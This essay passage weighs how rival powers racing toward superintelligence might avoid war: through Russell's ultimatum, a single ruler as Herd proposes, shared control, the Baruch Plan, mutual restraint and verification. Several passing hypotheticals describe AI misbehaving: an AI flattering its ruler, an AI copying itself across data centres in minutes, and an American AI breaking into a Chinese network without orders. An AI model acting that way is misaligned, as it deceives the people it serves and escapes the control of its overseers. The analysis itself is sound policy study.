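Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced AI chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Katzke and Futerman list chip factories among the possible targets of an attack on an American AI project. If those factories were in Taiwan, China could attack the project's supply of new chips without striking the American mainland.

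But destroying the factories in Taiwan would not stop the chips already in American data centres from working. If the United States had enough of them to finish the project, the attack would come too late. China would therefore have a reason to act early, when the evidence that superintelligence was coming would be weakest. The United States might also go to war over Taiwan to protect its supply of chips.

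The two countries could fight such a war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, even if neither government believed in superintelligence. Once they were fighting, the third and fourth premises would be easier to satisfy. Delaney notes that attacks on American soil to damage AI would then seem less outlandish. Leaders who would not bomb a data centre in peacetime might add one to a list of military targets.

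## One ruler, shared control or agreement

Rivals could avoid destroying each other if one of them took control of the rest, if they ran the dangerous technology together, or if they stayed separate and kept to agreed limits. People have proposed all three since 1945. Most of the proposals describe a fairly safe world that would be hard to reach.

### Russell's ultimatum

In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell proposed using the American nuclear monopoly to bring the world under one authority. He expected little from a ban on atomic weapons. The Spectator (1947) reported his view that inspection might stop countries from making the bomb in peacetime, but that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them in wartime.

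Russell wanted the countries that favoured international control to form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join and threaten war if it refused. If it accepted, the Soviet Union would lose the right to arm itself and make war, but it could remain socialist. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) thinks it matters morally whether the person making such a threat expects it to work. From 1945 to 1947, Russell said publicly that the Soviet government would probably give way.

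By 1948 Russell was gloomier. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* (Russell, 1948), he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected them to overrun Western Europe and send nearly all its educated people to labour camps. He thought the Americans would have to drop their first atomic bombs on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach. He still concluded, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

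Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed 30 million people and a later nuclear war 500 million. If the Soviet Union had a 90 per cent chance of refusing the ultimatum, issuing it would have led to 27 million deaths on average. Waiting would have been far worse if the later war was nearly certain, but slightly better, at 25 million deaths on average, if its chance was 5 per cent. Russell thought that without world government a great war would probably come sooner or later, unless the West surrendered. His proposal depends heavily on that forecast, and no such war has happened so far.

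Soviet leaders also had reason to refuse Russell's terms because the alliance could have demanded an end to communism once they had disarmed. Russell's assurance that they could keep their system was no easier to enforce than Belmark's promise to behave after finishing its shield.

Anyone who plans to rule through a temporary lead also has to guess how long it will last, and may lose it while waiting for better odds. Military strategists had told Russell that in a few years the West would be in a better position and Russia would still have no atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested one fifteen months after he wrote the letter.

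Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* compares Russell with Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government. Einstein would have invited the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, started without it while still hoping to win it over. This plan avoids Russell's ultimatum but leaves the most dangerous rival outside the government with its own weapons. Russell gave up the threat once both sides had hydrogen bombs.

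### A ruler with nothing to fear

Seth Herd earlier argued that the owners of obedient AI would be under pressure to attack each other. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) argues that if people do build obedient superintelligence, the least bad option may be for one person or a small group to control it.

Herd argues that most people, including most powerful people, feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. In his view, past rulers did terrible things mainly because they were greedy, frightened or badly informed. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would not need anyone's labour or fear a coup, and would get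 accurate advice. He could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd also expects such a ruler to become a better person over decades of safety and reflection.

Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent and the chance of a good or very good one at 90 to 99 per cent. He says he is very uncertain and that it would be safer not to build such AI until people understand it better. The dangers he lists include a sadist who never improves and a decent ruler who makes a huge moral mistake, such as ignoring the suffering of conscious AI, and never corrects it.

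The essay grew out of a debate with a writer called cousin_it, in which the two sides exchanged and revised statements for about a month and still disagreed. cousin_it notes that Leopold treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, and concludes that what matters is how much more power a ruler has than his subjects. A ruler who doesn't need people's labour has no reason to exploit them, but he also has no practical reason to keep them. He might prefer to create new creatures that please him more, or force everyone to live by his religion.

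They also disagree about whether rulers would want honest advice from an AI. In cousin_it's view, rulers want an AI that agrees with them and would not accept one that questioned their decisions. Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask a superintelligence for flattery and would remember having asked. But he accepts in a footnote that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this will lead them to tell their AI to flatter them. This is a large concession because much of his optimism depends on the AI being an honest adviser.

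No ruler has ever been as secure as the one Herd imagines. He fairly argues that this makes history weak evidence against him, but it also leaves him with very little evidence for his own estimate. The way people win power is a reason to be more pessimistic. If 1 per cent of people would be monstrous as absolute rulers, and such people are ten times as likely as others to win power, the chance of a monstrous ruler is about 9 per cent, near the upper end of Herd's range.

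A monstrous ruler would also be much harder to remove than any tyrant so far. Stalin died, and foreign armies defeated Hitler. A singleton has no foreign enemies, and superintelligence might keep its ruler alive indefinitely and detect every plot. *Resilience via fragmented power* argues on these grounds that concentrated power makes both catastrophe and the permanent triumph of bad values possible. Dividing power does make it harder for one person to impose bad values on the whole world. But if everyone who holds a share of power has a weapon that can destroy everyone, further division increases the number of people who could use one.

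Herd's estimate also leaves out the struggle to become sole ruler, which may itself be the war that everyone wanted to avoid. If that struggle has a 30 per cent chance of ending in mutual destruction, and a sole ruler, once secure, has a 5 per cent chance of being horrible, then the chance of a good outcome is about 67 per cent. A balance with a 0.4 per cent yearly risk of destruction has about the same chance of lasting a century.

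Over two centuries, however, the balance's chance of lasting falls to 45 per cent, while the struggle for sole rule happens only once. This is probably the best argument for a single ruler. It is strongest if the winner has a decisive strategic advantage and the others give in without fighting, and much weaker if they can still retaliate. Herd thinks several owners are most likely to last if the United States and China advance side by side, with nuclear weapons deterring each from sabotaging the other. An attempt to take over would also be most dangerous under those conditions.

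### A few rulers who restrain one another

Shared control by a small group might avoid both a fight until one side wins and rule by one person's whims. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over the companies that build superintelligence. The two governments would then stop anyone else from building it, much as the nuclear powers have tried to stop the spread of the bomb. Ordinary people could still use AI, for instance to develop new medicines, but the AI would refuse to make weapons.

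The post argues that even if only a handful of people ruled, everyone else might live very well. Suppose ten rulers equally divide an economy a thousand times larger than today's. If one gives away 1 per cent of his share and the other nine give nothing, the rest of humanity receives as much as the whole world now produces.

The other nine might want those resources for themselves. According to the post, they could not take them because the generous ruler would also have unstoppable weapons. The post compares his position to North Korea's against the United States. Superintelligent AI might also let the rulers make unbreakable promises to each other.

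A commenter on the post objects that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, many of them more than being generous. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms allowed a peasant to kill a knight, so they need to remain able to threaten the powerful. North Korea's weapons protect its government from foreigners, but its citizens have nothing comparable to use against the government. The post's author later conceded that the post gave too little weight to rulers who want bad things.

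The North Korean example seems to weaken the argument more than it supports it. If each ruler is safe from the others, a cruel ruler is as safe as a generous one, and how well people live depends on whose territory they live in. The other rulers might also doubt a generous ruler's threat to go to war to protect the public, because the war could kill most of the people he wanted to protect.

The commenter's remedy is also risky. He or she welcomes cheap offence-dominant weapons because they make the powerful afraid of everyone else. A rifle lets a peasant threaten a knight, but an engineered disease would let him threaten the whole district, including people who have done nothing to him. The commenter replies that small groups could only harm the strongest powers, never defeat them, but even if that is true, the harm could be enormous.

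Shared control also leaves most of the dangers of rivalry in place. In the ruling-coalition model, members who could destroy everyone were hard to purge even when they became reckless. A group of rulers would need rules for dealing with such a member, and if they could enforce those rules, they would be close to forming a common government.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed something like a common government for atomic energy alone. Most of the plan came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer had drafted that spring. They did not think inspectors could reliably catch a country that was turning a civilian plant to military use, so they proposed forbidding countries to run dangerous plants. An international authority would own the uranium, the refineries and the reactors that could be used for bombs, and anyone else running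 such a plant would obviously be cheating.

The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would have them all. This was a sensible answer to the commitment problem, because a country is more willing to join a scheme if it could survive the scheme's collapse.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. In his 14 June speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and said no country should be able to veto that punishment. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

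Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once an adequate system of control was working. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the first step would have been a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up little, and the Americans could then have backed out, losing very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

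Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw the problem at the time. He said the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the United States didn't know how far its science had progressed or how much uranium and thorium it had, and that Baruch was asking it to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to proceed.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have given up its bombs before knowing what the Soviet Union was building. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan.

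Dividing a deal into small steps can make it easier to trust. Suppose a completed deal is worth 6 each to Arden and Belmark, but Arden could gain 10 by cheating after Belmark has done everything it promised, so Arden would cheat. If they divide the deal into ten equal steps and take turns, Arden can never gain more than 1 by cheating, so it does better to continue.

But some steps are hard to divide or reverse. Once American planners had learned where the Soviet mines and plants were, the Soviet Union could not have undone the disclosure. The United States could have rebuilt any bombs it destroyed, because its scientists would still have known how. An exchange of steps that looked equal might therefore have strongly favored the United States.

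A better order would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that it would have failed for other reasons. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or even desirable.

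Baruch's argument about the veto may have mattered less than it seemed to. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had a veto in the United Nations. The harder problem was getting through the early steps, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would yet have anything to protect it if the other backed out.

### World government or mutual restraint

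Bostrom thinks the world may eventually need much stronger institutions than the Baruch Plan's authority. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he argues that if technology gives states strong reasons to devastate each other, safety requires a reliable way to make them cooperate. If the danger comes from small groups, it also requires policing good enough to stop nearly anyone who starts to build a devastating weapon. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors them for suspicious behaviour.

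Bostrom warns that people with a bad ideology could take control of a world government and end political progress, since nobody outside it could show that a better system worked. A surveillance system built only for emergencies would also be dangerous, because somebody might switch it on for other reasons. He does not claim that the world should build these systems now, but a government that began building a surveillance system only after the first cheap weapon appeared might be too late.

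The political theorist Daniel Deudney proposes an alternative to both a world ruler and a world of unrestrained rivals. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection from both anarchy and tyranny, and that institutions whose parts restrain one another can provide it. He calls such an order a negarchy. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states had given up much of their independence but kept their own militias, and the federal army was small.

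For nuclear weapons, this might mean that Arden and Belmark store their warheads away from their missiles, with officers from both countries at every store. Neither could prepare an attack without the other noticing, and they would not need a world police force. Requiring several people to agree to a launch would also limit what one ruler could do.

Deudney's American example ended in civil war, so mutual restraint can fail when the members disagree deeply enough. It also requires that rivals have time to respond. A militia took weeks to assemble, and soldiers need hours or days to put warheads back on missiles, but an AI that could copy itself to a thousand data centres in minutes might leave its rivals no time. Mutual restraint therefore seems more promising for weapons with large physical parts than for software, although governments could still apply it to the chips that run the software.

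### What an agreement would have to show

Rivals that keep their independence can still agree on limits, but each needs to know that it would discover serious cheating early enough to respond. Suppose a secret project would take twelve months to give Arden a dangerous lead, and Belmark would need four months to respond. Inspectors must find the project within eight months. If they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it in time is 83 per cent. If AI shortens the project to five months, they have only one month to find it, and their chance falls to 20 per cent.

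Belmark must both find the cheating and be sure enough of it to act, and false alarms make it harder to be sure. If inspectors check a thousand sites a year and wrongly accuse 1 per cent of them, they will make ten false accusations a year. Governments may start to ignore accusations, or one might go to war over a mistake.

Inspection can also help an enemy plan an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have been hard in 1946 to design inspections that gave the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. If Arden let Belmark's inspectors count its missiles but kept the hiding places secret, the inspectors could not rule out a second, undeclared set.

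The two superpowers later had more success with narrower deals. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on arms control. Those agreements limited missile silos, submarines and other things that each side could largely count with its own satellites. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that for superintelligence, too, partial and targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly.

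AI is harder to limit in this way, because satellite images can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic advantage once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas nobody knows of a similar point for AI. An agreement on AI would therefore need to detect much smaller violations, since a country might gain a great deal by hiding one training run but would gain very little by hiding fifty extra warheads from a rival with a thousand.

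### Talks and calls for a slower pace

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not announced any limits on it. After a meeting between Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. In its statement, China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

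The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves nothing else. If an American AI broke into a Chinese network without orders, Washington could tell Beijing before it mistook the break-in for an attack. This would help only if Beijing believed the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same thing.

Some AI developers want to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need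 to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord relies on the companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump has said that the United States will not slow AI down. Companies that agree to audits can still race each other, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

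Outside evaluators could become part of a future agreement because they could see what a company was training. Evaluators in American laboratories would reassure China only if it trusted them, and the United States would want evaluators it trusted in Chinese laboratories. Each government would have to decide how much to let the other learn about its best AI, and the two would have to agree on which should open its laboratories first.
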